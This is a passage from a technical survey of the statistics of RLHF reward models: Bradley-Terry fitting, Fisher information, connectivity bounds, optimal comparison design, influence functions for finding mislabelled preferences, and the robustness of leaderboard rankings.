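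Xiao and colleagues ask why RLHF works so well when its reward model breaks so many of the rules that voting theorists consider essential. They answer that each pair usually goes to at most one annotator, so every recorded preference is 100% or 0%. They prove that if one response then beats all the others, the fit gives it the highest reward. This follows from the win-matching equation, because when every pair has exactly one label, a response's average win rate is the share of opponents it beats. Ranking candidates this way is called the Copeland rule. For datasets with several labels per pair, the researchers suggest replacing the labels with the majority's choice, which would keep B in first place in the example with near-duplicates.

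This defence is weaker when each pair has only one label, because the majority is then a single annotator, who may hold a minority view. A network that generalises across thousands of similar pairs will probably average over many such annotators, so its ranking will again follow the Borda count. Taking the majority of several labels per pair avoids this, but it treats a 51% preference and a 99% preference alike.

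Koriyama and Liang (2026), in *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment*, give another reason why a single reward may be good enough. They split pairwise preferences into a part that a reward can express and a remainder that it cannot. Measured in log-odds, the remainder is zero under Bradley-Terry and makes up the whole preference in the 70% cycle. They also consider Nash learning too pessimistic, because it optimises against the worst possible opponent, and propose a method that repeatedly replaces the current response with one that people tend to prefer to it. They prove that when the remainder is small, both methods stay close to the policy that a suitable reward would produce, and that two rounds of replacement capture most of the difference. The argument covers cycles but does not address how strongly people prefer a response. In the divided population the remainder is zero,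 since a reward margin of 0.14 reproduces the 53.6% exactly, yet the mean margin still has the opposite sign.

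## How accurately a finite set of comparisons fixes the reward

In the running example, 80 of 100 annotators chose A over B. Another 100 people with the same tastes might have split 75 to 25 or 85 to 15, which would have changed the fitted margin from 1.39 to 1.10 or 1.73. This sampling error remains even when the Bradley-Terry model is exactly right and comparisons link all the responses. Its size depends on how many comparisons the developers collect and which pairs they choose.

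### The information in one comparison

Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of features, $r=\eta^\top\phi(x,y)$. Let $\Delta$ be the difference between the features of two responses to a prompt, so that the first wins with probability $p=\sigma(\eta^\top\Delta)$. Let $z$ be 1 if the annotator picks the first response and 0 otherwise. The log-likelihood of the choice is

$$\ell=z\log p+(1-z)\log(1-p).$$

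The derivative of $\sigma$ is $\sigma(1-\sigma)$, so differentiating twice with respect to the weights gives

$$\nabla\ell=(z-p)\,\Delta,\qquad \nabla^2\ell=-p(1-p)\,\Delta\Delta^\top.$$

The Fisher information is the expected value of the second derivative with its sign reversed. It measures how sharply the likelihood falls as the weights move away from their best values. For one comparison it is

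$$I=p(1-p)\,\Delta\Delta^\top.$$

The information matrices of independent comparisons sum to $I_{\text{total}}$. In a large dataset, $I_{\text{total}}^{-1}$ approximates the covariance matrix of the estimated weights, so the standard error of a margin with feature difference $\Delta$ is approximately $\sqrt{\Delta^\top I_{\text{total}}^{-1}\Delta}$.

The information about a change in the weights along direction $v$ is $p(1-p)(v^\top\Delta)^2$. If the change shifts all rewards for a prompt by the same amount, then $v^\top\Delta=0$ and the information is zero.

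The factor $p(1-p)$ is largest for evenly matched responses and close to zero when one response is almost always preferred. Liu and colleagues conclude in their survey that a query with an almost certain outcome contributes little. The table shows how many comparisons of a single pair are needed to measure its margin with a standard error of 0.1.

| Share preferring the better response | Margin | Information per comparison | Comparisons needed |
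|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0.25 | 400 |
| 80% | 1.39 | 0.16 | 625 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 0.09 | 1,111 |
| 99% | 4.60 | 0.0099 | 10,101 |

A pair with a 99% preference is easy to rank, since a single label identifies the better response 99% of the time. Its reward margin is hard to measure because margins of 4 and 5 give almost the same preference rates, 98.2% and 99.3%.

### Standard errors in the running example

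The 100 comparisons of A with B give 100 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 16 units of information about their margin, so the standard error of the estimated margin is $1/\sqrt{16}=0.25$. For B and C, the information is 100 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 21, and the standard error is 0.22.

Nobody compared A with C, so that margin is the sum of the other two. The two sets of comparisons are independent, and their variances add:

$$\mathrm{SE}(m_{AC})=\sqrt{\tfrac1{16}+\tfrac1{21}}=0.33.$$

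A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate.

| Pair | Margin | Standard error | 95% interval for the margin | Interval as a preference probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1.39 | 0.25 | 0.90 to 1.88 | 71% to 87% |
| B and C | 0.85 | 0.22 | 0.42 to 1.27 | 60% to 78% |
| A and C, through B | 2.23 | 0.33 | 1.58 to 2.88 | 83% to 95% |

These intervals account only for sampling error. If only 60% of people actually preferred A to C, the last interval would be just as narrow but far from the true value.

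Variances combine here like resistances in an electrical circuit. They add along a chain of comparisons, and when separate routes connect two responses, the information from each route adds. Adding 100 direct comparisons of A and C would reduce the standard error of their margin from 0.33 to 0.24.

For a very lopsided pair, comparing the responses through intermediate ones can require fewer labels than comparing them directly. Suppose two responses differ by a margin of 6. Three hundred direct comparisons would give a standard error of 1.16. If developers instead placed two intermediate responses between them, with neighbouring responses 2 units apart, and compared each neighbouring pair 100 times, the standard error would be 0.53. Direct comparison would need about 1,420 labels to match that. The indirect method relies on margins adding exactly, so it depends more on the Bradley-Terry model.

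### Connectivity

A developer usually wants accurate margins for many pairs, including pairs that nobody compared. Pukdee and colleagues summarise how well a comparison distribution supports this with a single number, which they call the connectivity degree. Take two candidate rewards $r$ and $r'$ from the class that the network can represent, and let $u=r-r'$. The connectivity is

$$\lambda_{\text{conn}}=\inf_{r,\,r'}\frac{\mathbb{E}_{(x,\{y,y'\})\sim w}\big[(u(x,y)-u(x,y'))^2\big]}{\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathrm{Var}_{y\sim Q(\cdot\mid x)}[u(x,y)]}.$$

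The numerator is the average squared difference between the margins that the two rewards assign to the pairs shown to annotators, which follow the comparison distribution $w$. The denominator is the within-prompt variance of the difference between the two rewards on the responses where the developer will use the reward, which follow a test distribution $Q$. Because the variance is taken within each prompt, per-prompt shifts do not count. The infimum selects the two candidates that are hardest to tell apart from the comparisons, relative to how much they differ in use. Connectivity is therefore the weakest signal that the data give about any difference that matters in use. It is zero if two candidates agree on every compared pair but disagree under $Q$.

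When each of $m$ responses to one prompt has its own free reward, this number comes from a standard object in graph theory. The Laplacian $L$ of the comparison graph is a matrix with $L_{ij}=-w_{ij}$, where $w_{ij}$ is the share of comparisons that involve responses $i$ and $j$, and with diagonal entries that make each row sum to zero. For any vector $u$ of reward differences,

$$u^\top L u=\sum_{i<j}w_{ij}(u_i-u_j)^2,$$

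which is the numerator above. If the test distribution is uniform, $\lambda_{\text{conn}}=m\lambda_2(L)$, where $\lambda_2$ is the second-smallest eigenvalue. The smallest eigenvalue is always zero and corresponds to the constant shift. The second is zero exactly when the graph falls into separate pieces.

In the running example, half of the comparisons are between A and B and half between B and C, and the connectivity is 1.5. The weakest direction raises A and lowers C by the same amount, which matches the large standard error of the margin between A and C. Comparing all three pairs equally often would double the connectivity to 3. Giving 99% of the comparisons to A and B would cut it to 0.045, although the graph would still be connected. Long chains also have low connectivity. For ten responses in a line, it is 0.11 if annotators compare only neighbours and 2.2 if they compare every pair.

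For a reward that is linear in features, let $\Sigma_w$ be the average of $\Delta\Delta^\top$ over the compared pairs and $\Sigma_Q$ the covariance matrix of the features under the test distribution, after centring them within each prompt. Then

$$\lambda_{\text{conn}}=\lambda_{\min}\big(\Sigma_Q^{-1/2}\,\Sigma_w\,\Sigma_Q^{-1/2}\big),$$

the smallest eigenvalue of the first matrix measured in units of the second. $\Sigma_w$ is the average Fisher information without the factor $p(1-p)$, so connectivity depends on which pairs people compare but not directly on how lopsided their choices are.

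### What the bounds guarantee

Pukdee and colleagues use connectivity to bound the error of a fitted reward. Assume that the true reward lies in the network's class and that all rewards are between $-B$ and $B$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the fitted margins $\hat m$ and true margins $m^*$ satisfy

$$\mathbb{E}_Q\big[(\hat m-m^*)^2\big]\le\frac{C}{\lambda_{\text{conn}}\,c_B}\left(\mathfrak{R}_n+M_B\sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\delta)}{n}}\right).$$

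The average is over pairs of responses drawn independently from $Q$, and $C$ is a fixed constant. $\mathfrak{R}_n$ is the Rademacher complexity, which measures how well the class can fit random labels on $n$ comparisons. The other constants are $c_B=\sigma(2B)(1-\sigma(2B))$ and $M_B=\log(1+e^{2B})$.

The proof first uses standard learning theory to bound how far the fitted reward's expected loss can exceed the minimum. The curvature of the loss is at least $c_B$, so a small excess loss implies a small error in the margins of compared pairs. Dividing the bound on this error by the connectivity then extends it to the pairs on which the developer will use the reward.

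A second result concerns accuracy, the share of test pairs that the fitted reward puts in the right order. If the error in a margin is smaller than the margin itself, the order is right. It follows that

$$\text{accuracy}\ge\sup_{k>0}\left[P_Q(|m^*|\ge k)-\frac{E}{k^2}\right],$$

where $E$ is the bound on the mean squared error. The first term counts pairs with a margin of at least $k$, and the second limits how many of them could have an error that large.

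Suppose the test pairs are A–B, B–C and A–C in equal numbers, and $E$ is 0.1. All three margins are at least 0.85, so the guaranteed accuracy is $1-0.1/0.85^2$, or 86%. If every true margin were half as large and $E$ stayed the same, the guarantee would fall to 45%, below the 50% expected from random guessing.

But $E$ also grows with the margins. The factor $1/c_B$ is 9.5 when rewards lie between −1 and 1, 405 when they lie between −3 and 3, and about 22,000 when they lie between −5 and 5. The $p(1-p)$ term in the Fisher information reflects the same effect. With larger margins, the ranking can tolerate more error, but each label contains less information about the size of the margin. The bound treats every pair as if it had the largest margin allowed, so it overstates the error when only a few margins are extreme.

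The choice of pairs can further reduce accuracy. The researchers varied the distribution of losing responses in their artificial data. Connectivity peaked at about 4.0 when the losers were close to a random selection. It fell to 0.03 when the losers came overwhelmingly from the worst responses and to 0.006 when they came overwhelmingly from the best, because the same few responses kept recurring. Accuracy was poor when connectivity was very low, but high connectivity did not ensure good accuracy.

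The researchers also spaced the true rewards evenly without changing their order. This widened the smallest margins and substantially improved accuracy when data were scarce. In a further test, they multiplied all the rewards by a constant and chose the losing responses to maximise connectivity. This choice improved accuracy when the rewards were large, but it could not compensate for small rewards, which left most margins too narrow for reliable ranking.

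### A test on four preference datasets

Pukdee and colleagues then looked for the same pattern in real preference data. They trained a reward model on 10,000 pairs from each of four datasets, fitting only a final linear layer on features from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF emphasise safety, SHP consists of preferences among Reddit comments, and UltraFeedback covers general instructions. They tested all four reward models on the same test pairs from UltraFeedback.

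| Training data | Average margin | Connectivity (units of 0.0001) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 11.26 | 8.96 | 82.2% |
| SHP | 8.83 | 15.14 | 78.4% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.53 | 0.85 | 74.8% |
| HH-RLHF | 10.77 | 3.30 | 74.0% |

The researchers interpret the table as evidence that better connectivity and larger margins both help. SHP beats the two safety datasets despite its smaller margins, which they attribute to its better connectivity. They explain UltraFeedback's first place by its combination of good connectivity and the largest margins.

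Four datasets are too few to establish this. The rankings by connectivity and by accuracy have a rank correlation of 0.6, and a random ordering of four items would do at least that well about one time in five. With two explanatory factors, it is also easy to explain any exception to one by the other. UltraFeedback should do best on almost any theory, since its training and test pairs come from the same source. PKU-SafeRLHF has a quarter of HH-RLHF's connectivity and a slightly smaller margin, but it scored 0.8 points higher, a difference well within the noise across the five repetitions.

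The connectivity values are puzzling. This experiment used a version of the measure that should equal 1 when training and test pairs follow the same distribution, but UltraFeedback scored 0.0009 against its own test set. This may be partly because the smallest eigenvalue of a matrix with thousands of dimensions is very hard to estimate from 10,000 pairs. The values might still be useful for comparing datasets, but not as absolute measures of coverage.

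The researchers also relabelled the test set with an 8-billion-parameter Skywork-Reward-V2 model, so the accuracy figures, including the 82.2%, measure agreement with another reward model rather than with people. That model is built on Llama 3.1, so a linear layer on Llama features may imitate it more easily. A more convincing test would vary the choice of pairs within one dataset and use fresh human labels.

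### Convergence rates for neural reward models

Sun and colleagues point out that estimating a separate score for each of $N$ responses takes at least on the order of $N\log N$ random comparisons. A typical preference dataset has only $N/2$, so theorems about neural reward models have to assume that similar texts have similar rewards.

Sun and colleagues prove that, under such a smoothness assumption, a network's predicted preference probabilities approach the true ones as the data grow. The predicted margins also approach the true ones, but the error in a margin is roughly the error in the probability divided by $p(1-p)$. An error of half a percentage point changes the margin by 0.02 near an even split and by 0.4 to 0.7 near 99%.

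Luo, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks*, derive a rate for the reward itself. If the true reward has smoothness $s$ (roughly, the number of times one can differentiate it) and depends on $d$ input features, the squared error shrinks in proportion to

$$n^{-s/(d+2s)},$$

apart from logarithmic factors. The bound also contains the reciprocal of $\lambda_2(L)$, so it becomes useless if some responses are hardly ever compared.

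The paper also bounds the regret, which is the reward lost by choosing the response with the highest estimated reward instead of the truly best one. The regret is smaller if the best response usually wins by a clear majority. The bound assumes a limit on the share of prompts where the best response wins only narrowly, and a number $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 describes how rare such prompts are. The exponent for the regret is the exponent above divided by $3-2\alpha$. The table shows the result for ten features and a smoothness of 2.

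| How clear the best response is | Rate at which the regret bound shrinks | Extra data needed to halve it |
|---|---|---|
| No condition (α = 0) | $n^{-1/21}$ | 2.1 million times as much |
| Intermediate (α = 0.5) | $n^{-1/14}$ | 16,384 times as much |
| Near-ties almost absent (α close to 1) | $n^{-1/7}$ | 128 times as much |

Clear preferences greatly improve the convergence rate, but even the best rate is slow, and a real reward model has thousands of features rather than ten. The theorem also assumes a fixed set of responses that recurs across prompts, whereas a language model writes new text each time. The result shows that neural reward models can in principle learn the correct reward. In practice they work with tens of thousands of comparisons, which must be because their features already capture most of what people care about. The theorem does not assume such features.

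In an accompanying simulation, Luo and colleagues replaced the preference probabilities of 10% to 80% of the training pairs with random values between 40% and 60%. Regret rose with the share of altered pairs, and they conclude that developers may need to filter out ambiguous comparisons. The altered labels no longer reflected the true rewards, so this result is compatible with the Fisher information being largest at 50%. Filtering out all close votes would remove misleading ones caused by careless annotators, but it would also remove votes split between equally good responses, which are valuable evidence that the margin is small.

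*A Tighter Bound for Reward Learning in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, by Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), bounds the error in the network's parameters. An earlier bound for nonlinear rewards contained a term that did not shrink with more data. The new bound removes that term and falls in proportion to $\sqrt{d/n}$, where $d$ is now the number of parameters, so four times as much data halves it. The bound requires the average of $gg^\top$ over the comparisons to have no zero eigenvalue, where $g$ is the gradient of a pair's margin with respect to the parameters. Each comparison can raise the rank of this matrix by at most one, so a network with billions of parameters and a few tens of thousands of comparisons cannot meet this requirement, though a linear layer on fixed features can.

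### Confidence intervals for margins

When the features are fixed, the standard error formula from the start of this section gives a confidence interval for any margin. If the interval includes zero, the data are not enough to tell which response is better.

Liu, Lu and Sun (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, extend the method to annotators of varying reliability. They multiply the margin by a factor that depends on the annotator's characteristics, and estimate this factor together with the reward. Multiplying the two makes the loss non-convex, and the algorithm alternates between improving the estimate of the reward and that of the factor. Estimating reliability as well generally widens the intervals for the reward.

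In simulations with 200, 400 and 600 comparisons, the nominal 95% intervals contained the true parameter 95.8%, 94.8% and 95.2% of the time. The intervals were wide, however. With 600 comparisons their average length was 1.26, even though the model had only three reward features and none of the true parameters was larger than 0.5.

The paper's interval for the difference between two responses' rewards is less reliable. It adds the variances of the two estimated rewards, on the grounds that different language models wrote the responses independently. But the errors in the two rewards are still related, because the same fitted weights produce both. If each reward has a standard error of 0.3, the method gives 0.42 for the difference. If the responses are similar and their errors have a correlation of 0.9, the correct value is 0.13, so the interval is too wide and will miss many real differences.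 If the correlation is −0.5, the correct value is 0.52, so the interval is too narrow. The paper also offers an upper limit for dependent responses, 0.6 in this example, which is safe but makes the interval even wider. Applying the standard error formula directly to the difference in features avoids the problem.

All these intervals are calculated with the features held fixed. Developers normally train the whole network, so an interval based only on the last layer omits the uncertainty in the other layers. Liu and colleagues note that developers also often choose comparisons based on earlier answers, which violates the assumption that the data are independent. They regard valid inference under these conditions as largely an open problem.

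### Choosing which pairs to compare

Some comparisons carry much more information than others, so developers need fewer labels if they choose the comparisons well, which statisticians call optimal design. The D-optimal design maximises the determinant of the total information matrix, which minimises the volume of the region in which the weights plausibly lie.

The next table applies this to the running example and shows what another 100 comparisons would achieve if the developers used them all on one pair.

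| Next 100 comparisons | Determinant | Standard error, A–B | Standard error, B–C | Standard error, A–C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 336 | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.33 |
| A with B | 672 | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.28 |
| B with C | 672 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.29 |
| A with C | 659 | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.24 |

Repeating one of the existing pairs is slightly better by the determinant criterion, but comparing A with C is better for keeping the largest standard error low. The best design therefore depends on how the reward will be used, and relying on a single criterion can hide this.

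Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, tested D-optimal selection on reward models for text. The information depends on the unknown preference probabilities, so they estimated these with the current reward model, collected a batch of labels, retrained and repeated. Because searching every possible batch would be infeasible, they scored each candidate pair by how strongly the information matrix's determinant changes with the pair's weight, and took the highest-scoring pairs.

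One study compared eight selection rules on two datasets with features from three language models. One rule picks the pairs whose predicted preference probability $p$ is closest to 50%, which maximises $p(1-p)$ but may choose many similar pairs. Another picks the pairs with the largest predicted margins. A third spreads out the feature differences and ignores the predictions. The D-optimal rule, which balances closeness to 50% with variety among the pairs, produced better rankings of new responses and more stable training than the alternatives. It did better still with small batches and frequent retraining.

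Shen and colleagues present these gains as learning curves and don't report the share of labels saved, so the gains are hard to weigh against the cost of running the procedure. They also used an existing reward model in place of human annotators. This matters most for their finding that comparisons across different prompts improved every method, since such comparisons may be much harder for people than for a reward model.

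Choosing which pairs to compare carries a further risk if the Bradley-Terry model is wrong, because it changes the distribution of comparisons and therefore the reward the fit converges to. A developer could guard against this by setting aside some randomly chosen pairs and checking the fitted probabilities against the preferences recorded for them.

### Choosing whom to ask

The survey by Liu and colleagues also describes methods that choose annotators. Suppose annotator $j$ picks the first response with probability $p_j=\sigma(b_j m)$, where a larger $b_j$ means more consistent choices. The information in that person's label is

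$$b_j^2\,p_j(1-p_j)\,\Delta\Delta^\top.$$

A consistent annotator is most useful on close pairs, and can be less informative than a less consistent one when the margin is large. For a pair with a margin of 0.5, a label from an annotator with consistency $b=2$ carries 3.3 times as much information as a label from one with $b=1$. For a pair with a margin of 4, it carries one-thirteenth as much, because the more consistent annotator's choice is almost certain in advance.

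One recent method chooses conversations and annotators together by the D-optimal criterion. It must estimate each annotator's consistency from the same labels, which requires repeated judgements from each one. Many such methods also assume that an annotator is equally reliable on every subject.

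## How small changes in the preference data change the reward model

Sampling error describes how much a reward model would vary if developers collected a new dataset. Often only a small part of the data changes. The share of people who prefer one response might fall from 99% to 98%, a few annotators might record the wrong choice, or a filtering rule might remove some pairs. The dataset might also stay the same while someone rewords a response that the trained model scores. A reward model can be robust to some of these changes and sensitive to others.

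### A change in one preference probability

Let $a$ be the probability that people prefer A to B, and $b$ the probability that they prefer B to C. If nobody has compared A with C, the Bradley-Terry model predicts that preference, $p$, by adding the two margins:

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p}=\ln\frac{a}{1-a}+\ln\frac{b}{1-b},\qquad p=\frac{ab}{ab+(1-a)(1-b)}.$$

Xu and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment*, worked out how fast the prediction moves when $a$ changes. Differentiating both sides of the first equation with respect to $a$ gives

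$$\frac{1}{p(1-p)}\frac{\partial p}{\partial a}=\frac{1}{a(1-a)},\qquad \frac{\partial p}{\partial a}=\frac{p(1-p)}{a(1-a)}=\frac{b(1-b)}{[ab+(1-a)(1-b)]^2}.$$

In the running example, $a$ is 0.8 and $b$ is 0.7, so the slope is 0.55. Raising $a$ by one percentage point raises the prediction by about half a point. The slope becomes large when $a$ is close to 1 and $b$ is close to 0, or the other way round. In the first case, both A and C beat B almost every time, and the model calculates the margin between A and C as a small difference between two large margins, so a small change in $a$ or $b$ can change the prediction a lot.

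Xu and Kankanhalli give an example with $a=0.99$ and $b=0.02$, where the slope is about 22. They then change $a$ by roughly 1% in each direction.

| Share preferring A to B | Margin, A–B | Margin, B–C | Margin, A–C | Predicted share preferring A to C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 98.01% | 3.90 | −3.89 | 0.01 | 50% |
| 99% | 4.60 | −3.89 | 0.70 | 67% |
| 99.99% | 9.21 | −3.89 | 5.32 | 99.5% |

The paper reports 0.96 for the last prediction, but its formula gives 0.995. If $a$ and $b$ were equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, the slope under that formula would exceed 2 in only 7.4% of cases and exceed 10 in 0.3%.

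One objection is that nothing unusual happens to the rewards. In log-odds, the margin between A and C changes by exactly as much as the margin between A and B. Going from 99% to 99.99% looks like a small step only on the probability scale. It raises the odds from 99:1 to 9,999:1 and doubles the margin, and a slight disturbance in training would not cause such a large change.

In practice, sampling error would leave the prediction for A against C anywhere between 48% and 81%, even with 1,000 comparisons of each pair. Comparing A with C directly would be much more efficient.

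Xu and Kankanhalli also looked for abrupt changes in a language model trained on invented preferences among dogs, cats and birds. They used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which fits the language model itself to comparisons without a separate reward model. The first animal beat the second in 99% of the training pairs comparing them. The share preferring the second to the third varied from 0 to 100% in steps of 5 points, and no pair compared the first with the third. Comparatively small changes in that share moved the model from strongly preferring one of those two animals to strongly preferring the other. Some of these shifts happened where the formula predicts little sensitivity, and the researchers suspect that biases in the language model and difficulties in optimisation were responsible. The experiment therefore doesn't establish that the formula explains the abrupt changes.

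The paper concludes that developers must either accept this sensitivity or weaken very strong preferences, as regularisation does. It also proves that the sensitive region is smaller for rankings of three or more responses than for pairs. But this does not show that the underlying rewards are more stable, because the probability of a ranking is a product of several factors below 1 and so changes less in absolute terms anyway.

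### The influence of a single comparison

To find out what one comparison contributes, developers could delete it and train again, but repeating this for every comparison would be far too expensive. An influence function estimates the effect from a single trained model. Let $\ell_i$ be the loss on comparison $i$, and give it a small extra weight $\varepsilon$. The fitted parameters $\theta(\varepsilon)$ then minimise $L(\theta)+\varepsilon\,\ell_i(\theta)$, so the gradient is zero there:

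$$\nabla L(\theta(\varepsilon))+\varepsilon\,\nabla\ell_i(\theta(\varepsilon))=0.$$

Differentiating with respect to $\varepsilon$ and setting $\varepsilon=0$ gives

$$H\,\frac{d\theta}{d\varepsilon}+\nabla\ell_i=0,\qquad \frac{d\theta}{d\varepsilon}=-H^{-1}\nabla\ell_i,$$

where $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of $L$.

For the Bradley-Terry loss, $\nabla\ell_i=-(1-\sigma(m_i))\,\Delta_i$, where $\Delta_i$ is the winner's features minus the loser's. In a neural network, the gradients of the two rewards take the place of the features. Deleting the comparison corresponds to $\varepsilon=-1/n$. If the reward is linear in the features, $nH$ is the total Fisher information $I_{\text{total}}$, so deleting comparison $i$ changes the margin of a pair with feature difference $\Delta$ by approximately

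$$-\big(1-\sigma(m_i)\big)\,\Delta^\top I_{\text{total}}^{-1}\,\Delta_i.$$

A comparison has a large influence on the reward model's prediction for a given pair when the model assigned a low probability to its label, when the comparison resembles that pair, and when few other comparisons constrain the model in the same direction.

In the running example, 80 people chose A over B and 20 chose B, which gives 16 units of information about the margin. The table compares the estimates with the results of refitting.

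| Change to the data | Estimated change in the A–B margin | Exact change |
|---|---|---|
| Remove one vote for A | −0.0125 | −0.0126 |
| Remove one vote for B | +0.050 | +0.051 |
| Switch one vote from A to B | −0.063 | −0.061 |
| Remove 10 votes for B | +0.50 | +0.69 |
| Remove all 20 votes for B | +1.00 | Infinite |

The model gave A an 80% probability of being preferred and B 20%, so a vote for B has four times the influence of a vote for A. Influence estimates are excellent for single votes but poor for large groups. Each deletion leaves less information behind, so the next one has more effect, and adding up the separate influences doesn't account for this. In an extreme form of the problem, which statisticians call masking, no single observation looks influential, but removing several together changes the result a great deal.

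### Finding mislabelled comparisons

Developers usually care more about performance on trusted data than about one margin. If $L_{\text{val}}$ is the loss on a validation set, the influence of comparison $i$ on it is

$$-\nabla L_{\text{val}}^\top H^{-1}\nabla\ell_i.$$

A positive value means that giving the comparison more weight would increase the validation loss, so it is probably harmful.

Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, applied influence functions to reward models built on Llama-3-8B. They trained only 42 million added parameters, but the Hessian for these was still too large to invert directly. They used DataInf, which approximates the inverse of an average by averaging many simple inverses. They also compressed each gradient from 160 megabytes to 256 kilobytes. For 100,000 comparisons, compression took 11.1 hours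 and the influence calculation another 92 seconds, compared with 28.8 hours for DataInf without compression.

A test of the method used 15,000 comparisons from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of human preferences. One version switched 6.56% of the labels to favour longer responses, and another switched 4.17% to favour sycophantic responses, which flatter the user or agree too readily. The validation sets contained good responses without the bias in question. The area under the curve is the probability that a randomly chosen altered label gets a higher harm score than a randomly chosen unaltered one. It was 0.80 for length and 0.71 for sycophancy, compared with about 0.6 for the other scoring methods and 0.5 for guessing.

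The researchers then applied the length test to the original labels and asked people to review the 100 comparisons with the highest harm scores.

| Reviewed comparisons | Wrong label | Correct label | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 with the highest harm scores | 47 | 38 | 15 |
| 100 chosen at random | 13 | 69 | 18 |

The labels this method flags are wrong at more than three times the base rate, so it is useful for deciding which labels to recheck. It is less suitable for automatic deletion, since 38 of the 100 flagged labels were correct. These figures also depend on the reviewers' judgement, which is itself only human opinion.

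The results depend heavily on the validation set. Fifty examples were enough when they came from the same kind of data, but the AUC fell to 0.62 when the researchers used a validation set from HelpSteer2. This makes the method harder to use in practice, because developers need to know roughly which bias they are looking for and have trusted examples without it. Switching the most harmful labels and retraining improved accuracy on the targeted validation sets, but the researchers had also used those sets to choose which labels to switch.

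In another simulation, Min and colleagues used influence scores to teach a labeller, Bob, to judge like an expert, Alice. Both scored responses on correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, but gave these qualities different weights. Alice labelled 432 pairs and Bob 8,218. After they adjusted Bob's weights, his agreement with Alice rose by 15.8 percentage points, while the reward model's accuracy rose by only 2.2. The simulation assumed that Alice and Bob agreed on every individual quality, which makes the task easier than training a real annotator.

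Removing harmful comparisons has so far produced small gains. Fein and Aranguiz-Dias (2025), in *Influence Functions for Preference Dataset Pruning*, fitted a 1-billion-parameter model to about 8,500 pairs of short summaries. Deleting the 10% of pairs with the worst influence raised accuracy by 1.5%, which was not statistically significant on 1,000 test pairs. The setting was also unusual because the reward model's input left out the original posts, so its scores could not reflect whether the summaries were faithful to them.

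Fein and Aranguiz-Dias also tried gradient similarity, which takes less compute because it replaces the Hessian with the identity matrix. It was about as good as random selection at finding harmful examples but better than influence functions at finding helpful ones. Removing the 30% of examples it ranked as most helpful reduced accuracy to chance, while removing the 30% with the best influence scores left accuracy at about 56%. Fein and Aranguiz-Dias suggest that the Hessian matters mainly for harmful examples, because it distinguishes a surprising error from ordinary noise. The result also shows that a measure with a better theoretical basis can rank examples less accurately when developers have to approximate it.

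The derivation assumes that training has reached a minimum where the loss curves upwards in every direction. Large reward models often don't meet this assumption, because their training data may have no finite best fit and developers stop training before the margins grow too large. Min and colleagues note that DataInf's worst-case error grows with the square of the number of parameters in each layer, and that measuring the actual error is infeasible at this scale because it requires computing exact influences. The scores can find planted errors, which makes them useful for sorting labels, but this doesn't show that they predict the effect of deleting a label.

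### Removing a handful of votes

Leaderboards have few parameters, so they are quick to refit, and the effect of removing votes can be checked exactly. Chatbot Arena, now called LMArena, fits one Bradley-Terry score to each language model from users' votes. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) looked for the smallest number of votes whose removal would change the leader. For two closely ranked models, they calculated each vote's influence on the difference between the scores, removed the votes that most strongly supported the lead, and refitted all the scores. Refitting confirms every change the method finds, but the method can still miss smaller sets of votes because of masking.

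Removing 2 of 57,477 votes from Chatbot Arena was enough to swap the top two models, both versions of GPT-4. In those two votes, the model that moved up had lost to much weaker models, Vicuna-13b and StripedHyena-Nous-7B. The table gives results for this and other human-judged leaderboards. The fourth column is based on a more cautious ranking, in which models share first place if their confidence intervals overlap.

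| Leaderboard | Votes | Removals that change the leader | Removals that change the group sharing first place | Leader unchanged after removing a random 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 57,477 | 2 | 29 | 77% of trials |
| Vision Arena | 29,845 | 28 | 125 | 100% |
| Search Arena | 24,469 | 61 | 25 | 100% |
| WebDev Arena | 10,501 | 18 | 160 | 100% |
| MT-bench | 3,355 | 92 | 92 | 100% |

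Random removal has much less effect because the votes it deletes mostly cancel out. The worst-case removals all push in the same direction.

These small numbers do not necessarily mean that a lead is spurious. Suppose two evenly matched models meet $n$ times. The difference in their wins has a standard deviation of about $\sqrt n$, so a lead of $2\sqrt n$ wins is two standard errors from zero, and removing that many of the leader's wins erases it. This is 2% of the votes when $n$ is 10,000 and 0.2% when $n$ is a million, although the evidence for the lead is equally strong in both cases. Leads therefore tend to look more fragile in larger datasets when fragility is measured as a percentage of the votes.

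The two votes on Chatbot Arena are a more extreme case. A gap that small is well within sampling error, so it is sensible to conclude that the data did not separate the first two models. When Huang and colleagues left out all the second-placed model's contests, they had to remove 38 votes instead of 2 to change the leader, and 63 when they left out the second to fifth models. They suggest that MT-bench is more robust because it uses expert annotators and carefully designed questions. It also compares only six models, which may be further apart in strength.

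The researchers had GPT-5.1 examine the two decisive votes, and it judged both atypical of what a user would prefer. This is only weak evidence that the votes were mistakes, because the influence formula gives the most weight to surprising results. The votes it selects will usually be upsets, whether or not the voters had good reasons.

The likelihood, the influence formula, and the difference between random and worst-case removal all carry over directly to a reward network. The order of two responses should also be easy to reverse when their rewards are close and hard to reverse when they are far apart. The number of votes does not carry over, because all the responses share the network's parameters instead of having separate scores. As a result, one label can affect many rewards, but similar comparisons elsewhere in the data can limit its effect.

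Reversing one near-tie also matters less in a reward model, because no single pair decides which response ranks first. Reversing many would matter if the changes all went in the same direction, for example towards longer responses. Huang and colleagues tested only rankings of fixed competitors. Repeating their check on a reward network would mean retraining it several times without the selected comparisons, to separate the effect of removing them from the randomness of training.

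### Rewording a response

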